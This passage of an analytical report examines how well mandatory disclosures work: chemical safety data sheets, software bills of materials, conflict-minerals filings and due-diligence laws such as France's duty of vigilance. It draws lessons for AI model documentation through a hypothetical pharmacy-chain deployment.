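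The sheets follow the Globally Harmonized System, a set of United Nations standards for labels and data sheets. It prescribes sixteen headings in a fixed order, so first aid is always section 4 and protective equipment is always section 8. *An evaluation of engineered nanomaterial safety data sheets*, by Hodson, Eastlake and Herbers, explains that the United States moved closer to the system in 2012. The US workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), updated its standard again in May 2024 and is phasing in the changes. In the EU, a regulation that took effect in January 2023 requires additional details, including whether a substance disrupts hormones, according to the trade site ChemRadar (2025).

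The system also links each hazard to precautions. A product that burns skin gets the code H314, for "causes severe skin burns and eye damage". The standard lists the precautions for that code, including P280, the instruction to wear gloves, protective clothing and eye protection. The supplier therefore has much less freedom to soften the wording, and a worker does not have to deduce the precaution from the toxicology. If a model card reports a 4% error rate on medicines questions, the pharmacy chain has to work out the precautions itself.

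European law also requires suppliers to keep the sheets up to date and customers to act on them. Under REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, a supplier that learns of a new hazard must update the sheet without delay and send it to every customer it has supplied in the past twelve months. The customer must identify and apply suitable measures to control the risks described in the sheet. It also has the right to tell the supplier how it uses the chemical, so that the supplier can consider that use in its safety assessment. The EU's code for AI models has no equivalent duty to send customers updated documents.

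These are good rules on paper, and chemical suppliers have had decades to get used to data sheets. The sheets are still often wrong.

### Errors in the sheets

*Accuracy, comprehensibility, and use of material safety data sheets* (2008) reviewed 24 studies of the sheets, spanning more than 15 years. Most of the studies that checked accuracy found sheets that omitted some of the product's chemicals. Some of the missing chemicals were known to cause cancer or serious allergies, so a worker who read such a sheet carefully and followed every instruction could still have been in danger.

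The review predates the current format in most countries. More recent evidence comes from European inspectors, who check samples of sheets in projects coordinated by the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). ECHA described the results of the first project in a report, those of the second in *Preliminary results of enforcement project point to high rates of incompliance*, and those of the latest in a statement reprinted as Textination's *ECHA* (2024).

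| Inspection project | What inspectors counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | Sheets in the wrong language or without the necessary headings | 17% of sheets |
| Second, 2011–2012 | Companies that supplied faulty sheets | 52% of companies |
| Latest, reported in December 2024 | Sheets that broke the rules, including those new in 2023 | 35% of sheets |

These figures cannot confirm ECHA's report that compliance has improved, because each project counted something different. In the second project, inspectors examined 4,500 sheets at 1,181 companies, or about 3.8 per company, according to ECHA's *Final report of the second REACH enforcement project published*. If each sheet had a 17% chance of being faulty, independently of the others, about 51% of companies (1 − 0.83^3.8) would have had at least one faulty sheet. The 52% is therefore compatible with a failure rate per sheet as low as in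 the first project. It is also compatible with a much higher rate, if the faulty sheets were concentrated in a few careless companies.

Inspectors also choose which companies to visit. ECHA warned in its *Forum REF-5 Project Report* (2018), on another inspection project, that the results did not necessarily represent the whole market. A sheet can also break the rules without endangering anyone, for example by omitting a detail that matters only to a recycler. Even with these allowances, 35% is a lot for a document with prescribed headings and public inspectors. AI documentation has less experience behind it and no comparable inspections.

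A safety data sheet is useless to readers who don't know the language it is written in. Of 125 sheets that researchers collected in South Korea for the *National Survey of Workplaces Handling and Manufacturing Nanomaterials*, 15 were not in Korean, although the law requires them to be.

### How much workers understand

In *An international assessment of the comprehensibility of material safety data sheets (MSDSs)*, Conklin tested 117 employees of a multinational petrochemical company in 2003, 39 each in the United States, Canada and Britain. Participants answered questions before they got a sheet and again with the sheet in front of them. They understood about two-thirds of the information overall, but less than half of the information on health effects, the part most likely to matter to them personally.

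Participants were still satisfied that the sheets gave them what they needed to protect themselves. An AI developer that asks customers whether its model cards are helpful could likewise be told yes by people who missed the main warning.

A disclosure is worth less to a reader who only partly understands it. The good medicines test in the pharmacy example was worth 46 to a chain that read it properly. If the chain's reviewer overlooks half of the flags and the chain launches anyway in those cases, the chain can expect 0.76 × 100 − 0.11 × 300 = 43, compared with 20 without the test, so the test is worth only 23.

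Conklin compared safety data sheets written to the American, Canadian and European standards of the time and found no significant difference in how well people understood them. The groups were small, and the test took place before most countries adopted the sixteen-heading format, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from better design. Still, the result suggests that improving the layout is not enough. OSHA's *Hazard Communication in the 21st Century Workplace* had treated a standard approach to labels and sheets as one way to make them easier to understand. A fixed order surely helps readers find the section on first aid, but it doesn't help them understand the medical terms there.

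Simple symbols alone do not solve the problem either. In a South African study described in the *Review of the Literature on Determinants of Chemical Hazard Information Recall*, only three of twelve warning symbols were understood by more than half of the workers: the skull and crossbones (81%), the flame (61%) and the symbol for explosives (54%). In another study, 115 South African farm workers who used pesticides looked at ten pictograms from pesticide labels. More than half understood the instruction to wear gloves (about 75%), but none of the other nine pictograms reached that level. People seem to do best with pictures that resemble something they already know, or that show what to do. These results come from two groups of workers in one country, many of whom had little safety training, so they only weakly support linking each hazard to a precaution.

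Readers may also have too little time to find what they need in a long document. *Essential Safety Sheet in University Hospital and Healthcare Laboratories*, a recent study of hospital laboratories, describes the standard safety sheet as typically 8 to 16 pages long and hard to use in an emergency, and evaluates a shorter sheet for that purpose. The standard sheet has to serve both as a complete record and as instructions for someone with acid on their hands. A system card of several hundred pages has a similar problem if it is the only place where a customer can learn that a model is unreliable on children's doses.

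Most of these studies tested workers on the shop floor. An AI developer's documentation goes first to engineers, lawyers and purchasing staff, who have more in common with a factory's safety manager than with its workers. Britain's Health and Safety Executive tells employers that a data sheet is not a risk assessment and that they should use it to make their own. If safety managers do that well, a worker may be safe without understanding the sheet. But there is much less evidence about what safety managers do with the sheets than about workers, and the 2008 review found only that awareness and use were lower than they should be in the workplaces studied.

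### Lists of software components

Companies that buy software have begun to receive software bills of materials, which are intended mainly for machines to read. Each one lists the components in a program, many of which the seller took from elsewhere. In 2021 the US Department of Commerce set out seven basic fields for each entry, including the component's name, version, supplier and dependencies on other components. When somebody discovers a flaw in a component, the customer's software can search the lists and find every affected product.

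The need became obvious in December 2021, when researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component that many programs used to keep logs. Many organisations did not know which of their products contained it. One US government department spent 33,000 hours on its response, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel the government had set up to study major incidents. The board saw promise in bills of materials, but it found that the lists of the time were too inconsistent for customers to process automatically. Producers filled in the fields differently, and some left out version numbers, which customers need when only some versions of a component have a flaw.

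Governments have been the main source of demand for software bills of materials. A presidential order of May 2021 pushed federal agencies' suppliers to provide them, and since 2023 makers of internet-connected medical devices have had to submit one to the Food and Drug Administration when they seek approval. General federal policy loosened in January 2026, when the White House budget office withdrew its common rules on software suppliers' security and left each agency to decide what to require, including whether to ask for a bill of materials.

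The EU is moving in the other direction with its Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties are due to apply from 11 December 2027. Makers of products with digital elements will have to draw up a bill of materials in a common machine-readable format, covering at least the components they include directly. They will have to show it to the authorities on request, but the act does not oblige them to give it to customers. Similarly, under the AI Act, developers must show the test results in their technical file to the authorities on request but need not give them to customers.

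It is harder to establish whether recipients process the lists or merely file them. In a 2023 study, Boming Xia and colleagues interviewed 17 practitioners and surveyed 65 more. They found that the lists were not yet widely used and that good tools for using them were scarcer than tools for producing them. People who answer a survey on bills of materials have usually heard of them, so use across all companies was probably even lower. No one appears to have published a reliable count of how many lists recipients load into a scanner and how many they only file.

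Errors in the lists are also a problem when software reads them. In 2024 Sheng Yu and colleagues ran four popular tools for producing lists of software components on 7,876 open-source projects and found that the tools often disagreed about what a project contained. If a list omits a component, a scanner will report that the product is unaffected by flaws in it, though a human reader who expected the component might notice that it was missing.

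Complete lists can also produce too many alarms. A program may include a flawed component without ever running the dangerous part of it, and a customer who gets hundreds of such matches will have trouble finding the one that matters. Suppliers can therefore issue a companion file, called a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) document, that gives the status of each flaw in their product. The supplier must include an action for the customer, such as installing an update, if the flaw affects the product, and a reason if it doesn't. Pairing a flaw with an action is the software equivalent of linking H314 to P280, and the file saves customers from each having to do the same investigation.

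Software could help with chemical sheets too. The BlueGreen Alliance, an American coalition of labour and environmental groups, ran a pilot that found manufacturers understating health hazards. Its *Obstructing the Right to Know* describes a tool in development that would check sheets for missing or incorrect health information and show the results to employers and workers in plain form. The coalition is campaigning on the issue, so its account of the industry may not be neutral. The idea is still sound, because the sheets have fixed headings that let a program find the same item on every one.

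Automatic reading works best for facts that a program can match exactly. If the pharmacy chain knew that one version of a model had learned an outdated dose, it could search its systems for that version in seconds. A warning that the model "may be less reliable in specialised medical contexts" contains nothing specific to search for, so a person would have to decide what it meant for the assistant.

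### Who has to act on the document

Whether people read the documents tends to depend on whether it is part of their job. OSHA's standard makes employers train workers on the hazardous chemicals they handle and on how to use safety data sheets, and REACH requires the customer to apply the precautions. Neither rule guarantees that anyone learns much. In the larger South African study, about half of the workers reported any training in occupational health and safety, and it was unclear whether that training had covered warning symbols. However, an inspector can still question the employer if a worker isn't wearing gloves.

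The universities' purchasing staff had to make sure that a statement existed, and over 90% of universities had published one, compared with 73% of all the organisations covered. But no one at the universities had the task of reading a supplier's statement and deciding whether to buy elsewhere, and no inspector would have asked about it. An AI deployer that puts "model card received" on its purchasing checklist could likewise reach full compliance without anyone having to read the card.

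None of these studies compares similar companies with and without a person responsible for acting on the documents, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The training evidence has a similar weakness, because employers who train their staff well probably take other precautions too. Still, giving someone the job costs little compared with rewriting the documents, and the pharmacy chain already employs pharmacists. One of them could read the section on medicines before launch and have the authority to stop the launch.

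## Whether buyers changed what they bought

A pharmacist with the authority to stop a launch can act directly on what a document contains. Conflict-minerals reports and slavery statements go to people with less clearly defined roles, and researchers have looked for their effects in four places. If a phone maker reports that some of its tin may have come from a militia-controlled mine, customers may buy fewer phones and investors may sell their shares; the phone maker may get its tin elsewhere; smelters and mines may change how they operate; and people who live near the mine may see less violence, or more.

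Any of these can happen without the others. A phone maker can drop a smelter because it fears a campaign, even if its sales haven't fallen. A militia that can no longer sell tin might take over a gold mine. Some of the apparent disagreement about these laws comes from comparing studies of different outcomes.

### Sales and share prices

Maciá looked for customer and investor reactions to all 3,834 conflict-minerals filings made from 2014 to 2016. She sorted the filings by the risk a reader would see in them. Companies with "conflict-free" filings either had traced their minerals to certified sources or had no reason to think the minerals came from the DRC or its neighbours. Companies with high-risk filings reported that some minerals might have come from the region and that they could not confirm a clean source, which doesn't show that they funded a militia. The remaining filings were uncertain.

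Investors did not punish the riskier companies. Around the filing date, high-risk companies' shares rose by about 0.5% relative to the market, and conflict-free companies' shares fell by about 1%. Maciá calls these effects small, but they are the opposite of what Congress needed.

Maciá's results on revenue are weaker than her abstract suggests. The abstract reports higher revenues at high-risk companies, as her simpler models do. Her preferred model, which compares each company with its own past and adjusts for acquisitions, shows no significant effect of a high-risk filing. It does show that revenue was 2.6% lower in the quarter after a conflict-free filing. But the acquisitions data were missing for more than three-quarters of the observations, and Maciá counted each gap as zero. A company that sold a division would have both lower revenue and fewer suppliers to trace, and the model might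 not detect the sale.

Maciá suggests that audiences read the filings as signals of honesty. Tracing minerals is so difficult that a company claiming a clean supply chain may seem careless or untruthful, while one that admits a risk seems to have checked. Some evidence supports her, since the companies that reported the least risk had apparently done less to find it. The Responsible Sourcing Network, a non-profit, scored some of the filings out of 100, mainly on each company's effort. Conflict-free companies scored 22 points lower on average, and high-risk companies 11 points higher.

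But nobody asked the investors for their reasons. Maciá suggests that they may instead expect uncertified minerals to be cheaper, or fear that a false claim of innocence will bring a lawsuit. The honesty explanation is plausible for professional investors but much less so for shoppers, because hardly any of them read company reports.

In Maciá's model, each additional point in the non-profit's score was associated with 2.7% more revenue per quarter. Buyers' reactions to the scores can't be the only cause, because ten additional points would then raise revenue by about 30%. A growing company may have more money for both sales and compliance staff. The result is a reason to study such scores further, but it is a poor estimate of their effect on revenue.

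Other researchers found that investors did reward careful sourcing. Fayez Elayan and colleagues (2021) reported that share prices fell when companies disclosed buying minerals from the region. An early version of the study by Baik and colleagues linked a 24-point increase in the certified share of a company's smelters to a 0.6% rise in its market value over the five days around the filing (summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Real Effects of Conflict Minerals Disclosures*).

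That last result is compatible with Maciá's. A company may have mostly certified smelters and still fall into her high-risk group because of one uncertified smelter in the region, so investors could be rewarding evidence of checking in both studies. Elayan's result is harder to reconcile with hers, although Maciá points out that it covers a single year and doesn't separate certified sources in the region from uncertified ones.

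### What companies sourced

The companies' own purchases seem to have changed more than their customers' did. Baik and colleagues collected the smelter lists in conflict-minerals filings from 2014 to 2018. Among companies with usable lists, the average share of smelters certified as conflict-free rose from 44.6% to 81.9%. Using another organisation's data, they also found that the share of companies whose policy was to drop risky smelters if attempts at reform failed rose from 45.1% in 2015 to 64.3% in 2017.

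Some of the increase in certified smelters required no decision by a buyer, because when a smelter passes its audit, every company that lists it can report a higher percentage without changing what it buys. In the study's smelter data, 64 of 201 smelters (32%) had a certificate in 2014, compared with 174 of 289 (60%) in 2018. Smelters may well have sought certificates because American companies wanted them. If so, the law succeeded in changing how suppliers behaved, but that isn't evidence that buyers switched.

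The figures also leave out companies that named no smelters. Only 224 of 1,328 filers published a list in 2014, and 512 of 1,119 did in 2018. Companies whose lists would have embarrassed them had an obvious reason not to publish them.

Maciá found that the high-risk group grew from 7.0% of filers to 36.9% over much of the same period. The two trends are compatible. Nearly all the companies that moved into her high-risk group had been uncertain before, so they were probably learning about suppliers they already had. The average list in the study by Baik and colleagues named 170 smelters. If 81.9% of them had certificates, about 31 did not, and one uncertified smelter that bought from the region was enough to put a company in Maciá's high-risk group.

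Baik and colleagues then tested whether public attention made companies more careful. They measured attention by how often people downloaded a company's filing from EDGAR, the SEC's public database, excluding downloads by automated programs. The average filing had 84 downloads a year. They allowed two years for a response, because attention to a 2014 report could affect purchases in 2015, which the company would report in 2016.

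Each additional 100 downloads was associated with an increase of 1.2 percentage points in the share of certified smelters and a 4.5% higher likelihood that the company had a policy of cutting off risky smelters. The analysis controlled for the company's industry, size and finances. The researchers conclude that companies sourced more responsibly to protect their reputations.

More downloads are linked to a higher certified share, but the difference is small. Going from no downloads to the average of 84 is linked to a rise of about one point, while the average share rose by 37 points in four years. Downloads understate attention, since people can also read a filing on the company's website or learn about it from a campaign group. But the link may not be causal, because a company already under pressure from campaigners might have its filings downloaded more often and also change its smelters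 in response to that pressure.

The effect of certification is clearer. After a smelter was certified, about 23 more companies listed it than would otherwise have done so, an increase of about 9% given that the average smelter appeared in roughly 245 companies' filings. The estimate compares each smelter with its own past and allows for whatever else was happening in its country that year. An estimate using only year-to-year changes was lower, at about 17 companies, and the evidence for it was weaker.

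A listing is also an imperfect measure of a purchase, since suppliers' lists often include smelters that processed nothing for the company that requested the list. Companies may also be more willing to name a smelter publicly once it has passed an audit, so some of the 23 may already have been buying from the smelter before they named it.

### Suppliers, and bringing work in-house

Guoman She examined California's act in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Nonfinancial Disclosure* (2022). Companies covered by the act did more due diligence on their supply chains, and their suppliers' human-rights performance improved. The effects were stronger where campaign groups and shareholders pressured companies.

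This is some of the best evidence that a pure disclosure law can change conduct. It is also a reason not to judge such a law only by the documents companies publish. Most California retailers published the general statements described earlier, but a company can post a vague statement and still send more auditors to its factories.

However, a company can improve the average record of its suppliers either by persuading a factory to stop withholding workers' passports or by leaving that factory for a better one. If the company leaves, the workers at the old factory may be no better off. They may even be worse off if the factory finds a customer that doesn't check how it treats them.

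A company can also buy its supplier. Yu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs and Vertical Integration*, compared companies covered by California's act with similar companies outside it, from 2008 to 2014. The act raised a company's annual likelihood of acquiring a business in its supply chain by 1.4 percentage points, compared with a sample average of 3.0%. Most of the additional acquisitions were of businesses further up the chain, such as makers of parts and materials. The covered companies also had fewer suppliers and outsourced less of their production.

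Most of the covered companies had their headquarters in California, so a local boom in acquisitions could have produced the same pattern. But Yu found no similar rise in acquisitions outside the supply chain, and the result held when the comparison excluded California.

The effect appeared mainly in companies that sold to consumers, faced a high risk of lawsuits, or had campaign groups or socially minded investors watching them. In 2019, for example, a customer sued Nestlé, alleging that child slaves had harvested cocoa it labelled as sustainably sourced, and in March 2022 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. The law firm Gibson Dunn had predicted that interest groups would use companies' statements to put public pressure on them.

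A company that owns its production has more control over working conditions and can no longer blame an unknown subcontractor, but ownership does not guarantee better conditions. Yu measured who owned the production but not how the owners treated their workers. The result could also mean that the act favoured large companies, since a small retailer cannot afford to buy a textile mill.

AI developers do not have to report on their suppliers, so the same pressure would affect them differently. A developer that did not want to document its model for other companies could offer the model to fewer of them and sell finished assistants itself. Studies of the supply-chain laws cannot show how likely that is.

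### Leaving the region

The simplest way to avoid reporting on minerals from the DRC is to stop buying them. A company that does so gets a cleaner report without checking any Congolese mines. Its customers may approve, but miners lose income even if they never paid a militia.

Some of this happened, especially in the early years. Rwanda's mining minister told Congress in 2015 that the law was creating an "Africa-free" market in minerals instead of the intended conflict-free one. *Good Intentions Gone Bad?* (2023), a paper by the economist Jeffrey Bloem that GAO summarises, found evidence that the law reduced the number of workers at the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines in its data by 42% to 51%. Bloem suggests that men who lost their mining income had more reason to join armed groups, which could then commit more violence.

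American companies and a government ban both contributed to the loss of mining work in the eastern DRC. In September 2010, two months after Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, the DRC's president banned mining in three eastern provinces, and the ban lasted until March 2011. It covered much of the area that researchers treat as affected by the US law. The ban and buyers' first reactions came so close together that researchers cannot tell from the early figures how much of the lost work each caused.

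The withdrawal was not complete or permanent. Baik and colleagues report that the authorities later certified more mines and that exports from the DRC grew, which suggests that a legal market had developed. Campaign groups also began urging companies to stay and buy carefully. But the share of certified smelters cannot show how many companies took that advice, because a smelter can be certified whether it buys from well-run mines in the DRC or only from Australia, and a company gets the same credit for using either.

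The pharmacy chain could make a similar mistake by rejecting a model with a reported error rate and choosing one that nobody has tested. That would be the opposite of the honesty effect Maciá describes.

### Violence around the mines

Baik and colleagues also tested whether the filings reduced conflict. They divided Africa into about 10,000 squares, each 55 kilometres across, and recorded the conflicts in every square from 2010 to 2019. A square counted as a mining region if it or a neighbouring square contained a large industrial mine. They then checked whether conflict in the mining regions of the DRC and its nine neighbours changed after companies began filing in 2014.

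Conflict may rise or fall across a whole country, or around mines all over Africa, for reasons unrelated to American filings. Either kind of change would make a simple before-and-after comparison misleading, so the researchers used a triple-difference design, which removes both. The table illustrates the design with invented numbers of conflicts.

| Type of region | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
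| DRC and neighbours, mining | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| DRC and neighbours, no mining | 5 | 7 | +2 |
| Rest of Africa, mining | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| Rest of Africa, no mining | 4 | 5 | +1 |

In the DRC and its neighbours, the number of conflicts stayed the same in mining regions and rose by 2 in other regions, a difference of −2. In the rest of Africa, it rose by 2 in mining regions and by 1 in other regions, a difference of +1. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives the law's estimated effect, −2 − 1 = −3. In this example, the law gets credit for preventing three conflicts, although the mining regions of the DRC and its neighbours had as many as before.

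The number of conflicts in those mining regions was 34.6% lower than the comparison would predict. The probability of at least one conflict in a square in a given year was 3.3 percentage points lower, against an average of about 16% for all squares. Conflict in the mining regions of the DRC and its neighbours also became less sensitive to rises in mineral prices, which fits the idea that armed groups could no longer profit as easily from the minerals.

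Baik and colleagues warn in a footnote that the estimated 35% reduction may reflect conflict holding steady in these mining regions while it rose elsewhere, as in the invented example. Their mining data also do not separate the four conflict minerals cleanly from others, such as copper. The estimate also depends on the method. The early version of the study, described on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, compared mining regions only with other mining regions and put the reduction at about 15%.

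Baik and colleagues looked more closely at eastern DRC, where they had data on small mines worked largely by hand. After 2014, territories with more tin, tantalum and tungsten mines had less conflict than other affected territories, while those with more gold mines had more. Having the average number of tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, about 27, lowered the monthly probability of a conflict by 8.2 percentage points (22.8%), while having the average number of gold mines, about 63, raised it by 6.3 points (17.3%).

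These effects add to a general rise in conflict. In affected territories with no mines of either kind, the probability of conflict rose by 10.7 points compared with unaffected territories. A territory with 27 tin, tantalum or tungsten mines and no gold mines would therefore have had a net increase of about 10.7 − 8.2 = 2.5 points, subject to rounding. These estimates are hard to reconcile with an overall reduction in conflict in eastern DRC, where most mines are gold mines. The researchers urge caution about the overall effect.

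### Why the Government Accountability Office found no reduction

In 2024, GAO found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern DRC, and found that violence had spread around small gold mines. In the average affected territory with gold mines, a violent event was 43% to 95% more likely in any given month than before the law. In a separate analysis, GAO found that the rule probably had no effect in neighbouring countries.

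Earlier studies that GAO reviewed had similar findings. The economists Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim, in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (2017), looked at the years before 2013 and found that armed groups became more likely to loot and attack civilians. They suggest that groups driven from their mines robbed people to replace the lost income. Bloem found that the act roughly doubled the probability of conflict in the DRC through 2016. Nik Stoop and colleagues, in *More Legislation, More Violence?* (2018), found more battles, looting and attacks on civilians in territories with an average number of gold mines.

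Gold is easier to smuggle than the other minerals, and much of the DRC's gold goes to jewellers in the Middle East and Asia, who do not file reports with the SEC. An American disclosure rule could therefore reduce a militia's profits from tin without reducing its profits from gold.

The table compares the analyses by GAO and by Baik and colleagues.

| Analysis | Years of data | Effect counted from | Places compared | Result |
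|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baik and colleagues, Africa | 2010–2019 | 2015 | Regions with and without industrial mines, in ten affected countries and the rest of Africa | About 35% fewer conflicts than predicted |
| Baik and colleagues, eastern DRC | 2010–2019 | 2015 | Affected and other territories, by number of small mines | Less conflict with more tin, tantalum and tungsten mines; more with more gold mines |
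| GAO, eastern DRC | 2004–2022 | July 2010 | Affected and other territories, by number of small mines | No reduction; violence spread around gold mines |
| GAO, neighbouring countries | 2004–2015 | August 2010 | Eight countries and statistical estimates of how each would have fared without the rule | Probably no effect |

The measured effect on violence depends heavily on the starting date. GAO counts from the passage of the act because companies and governments began to react at once, while Baik and colleagues count from the year after the first filings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a territory had 10 violent events a year before 2010, 16 a year from 2010 to 2014, and 12 a year after that, while nothing changed elsewhere. Violence rose if we count from 2010 but fell by a quarter if we count from 2015. The law could have caused harm at first and some recovery later, and each study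 would describe part of what happened.

This probably explains some of the disagreement about eastern DRC. It is a weaker explanation for the Africa-wide result, because Baik and colleagues repeated that analysis with data going back to 2007 and found no sign that the affected mining regions had followed a different trend before the filings began.

The kind of mine is a better explanation there. The study of Africa covered industrial mines, whose owners employ guards and can call on the police. GAO studied small mines because armed groups interfere with them more. GAO also cites a 2019 study that found the expansion of industrial mining reduced battles between armed groups, and an expert who believes this is partly why security improved where tin, tantalum and tungsten are mined. Some of the improvement that Baik and colleagues attribute to the filings may therefore be due to the expansion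 of industrial mining.

GAO's analysis of neighbouring countries has the opposite weakness, because it counted violence in each country as a whole and a reduction around a few mines might not show in the national total. GAO's data for eastern DRC also run until 2022, while the data used by Baik and colleagues end in 2019. By 2022, M23, a rebel group backed by the Rwandan army, controlled territory in eastern DRC and was taxing households and crops there.

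The two studies agree on gold, and they differ less on tin, tantalum and tungsten than their headline findings suggest. GAO generally found no reduction in violence around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, but it did find less violence in the territories with the most of these mines and, oddly, in those with the fewest. I would be reluctant to draw strong conclusions from that pattern.

Experts told GAO that they would not expect the reporting rule alone to reduce violence meaningfully, since ethnic tension, corruption and neighbouring governments all contribute to it. Armed groups also have income that buyers cannot affect by refusing their tin. For example, UN investigators estimated that M23 made about $27,000 a month from people carrying goods across a single border crossing.

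### The request to end the rule

House Financial Services Committee leaders French Hill and Bill Huizenga (2026) used much of this evidence in their June request to the president. They argued that the rule had driven American companies out of Central Africa, left the region's minerals to China, failed to inform anyone, and made life worse for Congolese miners.

They cited GAO and Parker and Vadheim, but not Baik and colleagues. Their evidence on withdrawal and poverty comes mostly from 2014 and 2015, and includes testimony from Rwanda's mining minister, whose country had an obvious interest in selling more minerals. This evidence supports their claim that the law did harm in its first years, but it is little help in judging whether companies were still staying away in 2026, after a decade of audits.

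Hill and Huizenga also put the cost of compliance at $709 million and six million hours of staff time, figures first reported in 2015. That is a lot of money for reports in which companies usually could not identify the source of their minerals. The $709 million is still far below the SEC's original estimate of $3 billion to $4 billion for the first year and the $9 billion to $16 billion that the National Association of Manufacturers predicted.

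Ending the rule may be legally harder than waiving it. The act lets the president end the requirements once no armed group takes part in the minerals trade and benefits from it. That would be difficult to show, since researchers who visited 829 mines in eastern DRC between 2021 and early 2023 found armed groups at 29% of them, according to GAO. To revise or waive the requirements, the president needs only to determine that doing so serves national security. Hill and Huizenga suggested that a revised rule could cover fewer companies or require less frequent reports.

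As of early December 2026, the president does not appear to have announced a decision, and the repeal bill has not become law. Companies are divided about the rule. When the SEC considered changing it in 2017, several large companies, including Apple and Intel, opposed a rollback. Baik and colleagues counted 270 supportive comments among the 323 the agency received, although people who write to a regulator are rarely representative.

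If companies avoid the DRC because they fear a bad report, some might return after repeal and give miners work. If companies ask for certified smelters because of the reports, fewer smelters might pay for audits after repeal. Both could happen, since the companies that left may not be the ones that demanded certificates.

### Certificates, scores and readers

These findings fit together fairly well if disclosure worked mainly where an auditor or campaign group turned it into a simple signal. A purchasing manager can check whether a smelter is on the certified list without reading a filing, and an investor can look up a company's score. The studies by She and by Yu both found stronger effects where campaign groups were active, and the suppliers described earlier lost contracts because a data company had rated them poorly.

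It would also explain why companies changed more than their customers did. A company can respond to a campaign it expects, even if shoppers never hear of it. A commenter on the CLS Blue Sky Blog wrote that she had spent years pushing the suppliers of HP, Apple and then IBM to source ethically, and had wondered whether it meant anything to miners. Large buyers like these can refuse to buy without a certificate, whatever shoppers think.

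One weak point in the account is Baik and colleagues' finding that companies improved more when people downloaded their filings. This suggests that some readers had influence, even if it was small, but nobody knows who they were. The result supports the account if most of them worked for campaign groups, investors' advisers or large customers, but counts against it if they were ordinary shareholders acting on what they read.

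Researchers could test more directly whether certificates affect what companies buy by looking at smelters that lose them. If they do, the number of companies that list such a smelter should fall soon afterward. If the number doesn't fall, companies were probably choosing smelters for other reasons and reporting certificates where they existed. Researchers could also compare companies just inside and just outside the Responsible Sourcing Network's sample, which covered the largest companies in the industries most exposed to conflict minerals and grew from 51 filings in 2014 to 202 in 2016. If companies just outside the sample improved as quickly as those just inside it, the network's scores probably had little effect.

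A signal can change what buyers purchase without helping the people it is meant to help. Violence increased around gold mines anyway. Smuggled gold can reach a certified refiner, so a buyer who trusts the certificate, as the law intended, may still be paying a militia.

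## Whether a duty to act works better than a duty to report

If a company learns that its certified refiner bought smuggled gold, it can report what it found, keep buying from the refiner, and still comply with the US conflict-minerals rule. A due-diligence law would require the company to do something about the refiner. Such a law would also make ignorance riskier, because a judge or regulator could later ask what the company should have known.

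### From an audit in 2012 to a judgment in 2026

The French cosmetics company Yves Rocher bought a majority stake in a Turkish manufacturer in 2012. As Bright, da Graça Pires and Jouen recount in *The Yves Rocher Judgment*, an audit commissioned before the purchase had warned that Turkish companies tended to obstruct unions. Of the factory's 379 workers, 157 joined a union within a few months in 2018. Management dismissed 132 employees that May, many of them involved in the union campaign.

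By then, France's 2017 duty-of-vigilance law required Yves Rocher to have a plan. A company must map the serious risks in its own operations, its subsidiaries and its regular suppliers. It must then assess the riskiest parts, take steps to prevent harm, set up a channel for warnings and check whether those steps work. Yves Rocher's plans for 2017 and 2018 covered suppliers and subcontractors but left out its subsidiaries, so they did not mention the risk to union members in Turkey.

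In March 2026, a Paris court held that this omission was a fault and had contributed to the workers' loss. Yves Rocher had to look for serious risks across the whole group, though it did not have to guarantee that no manager would ever dismiss a union member. Neither its code of conduct nor the audit and settlement that followed the dismissals made up for the omission. The company argued that a better plan would at most have improved the chances of prevention. The court instead asked whether the company could reasonably have prevented the harm, given what it knew and could have known.

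In a British-style statement, the company could lawfully have described the supplier programme and left out Turkey. Under the French law, the 2012 audit became evidence against the company, which had not acted on it.

The court awarded only €88,000 in total, with €8,000 going to each of six former employees and €40,000 to their union, plus symbolic damages for two campaign groups. Another 72 claimants could not sue because they had accepted a settlement in 2019. The judgment came almost eight years after the first dismissals, and Yves Rocher had sold the Turkish business in 2024.

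It was the first award of damages under the law. *ESG Ratings and the French Duty of Vigilance Law* (Gerner-Beuerle, Gomtsian and Schuster, 2026) counts 13 lawsuits, four of them for compensation, and 10 further formal notices, which claimants must send before they sue. In most of the other lawsuits, the claimants ask a court to order a better plan. A union won such an order against the postal group La Poste in 2023 because the company's risk map was not detailed enough, and an appeal court upheld it in 2025. French companies can therefore lose in court over the kind of stock wording that British companies publish freely. But claimants also have to be specific. According to Simmons & Simmons' *French Duty of Vigilance*, a court dismissed unions' claims against the railway company SNCF in February 2025 because their evidence was not concrete enough to require a new risk map.

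### The laws after the cuts

| Law | Companies covered | Consequences of a breach | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, duty of vigilance (2017) | French stock corporations with 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, including subsidiaries | Court orders, with penalties for delay; damages | In force |
| Germany, supply-chain act (2021) | Companies with at least 1,000 employees in Germany | Fines of up to 2% of turnover; exclusion from public contracts | In force, with a narrower replacement planned |
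| EU conflict-minerals regulation (2017) | Importers of tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold above set yearly volumes | Each member state sets its own | In force since 2021 |
| EU due-diligence directive (2024, cut in 2026) | EU companies with over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover; foreign companies with €1.5 billion in EU turnover | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover; national liability rules | Companies must comply from July 2029 |

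The EU's conflict-minerals regulation puts the duty on companies that import ores and metals, not on phone makers. Importers must follow the same five-step international guidance that most American filers use, arrange independent audits and manage the risks they find. The rules cover conflict areas worldwide. Placing the duty near the smelter makes sense because the evidence of origin disappears there. But a company that imports only finished phones has no duty, and the penalties are weak. German officials, for example, can threaten an importer with a payment of up to €50,000 to make it comply.

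The EU directive was much broader when lawmakers passed it in 2024. It covered companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, and gave victims a common right to damages. The 2026 amendments raised those thresholds, capped fines at 3% and returned liability to national law, according to the European Parliament's summary. They took effect on 18 March 2026, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*.

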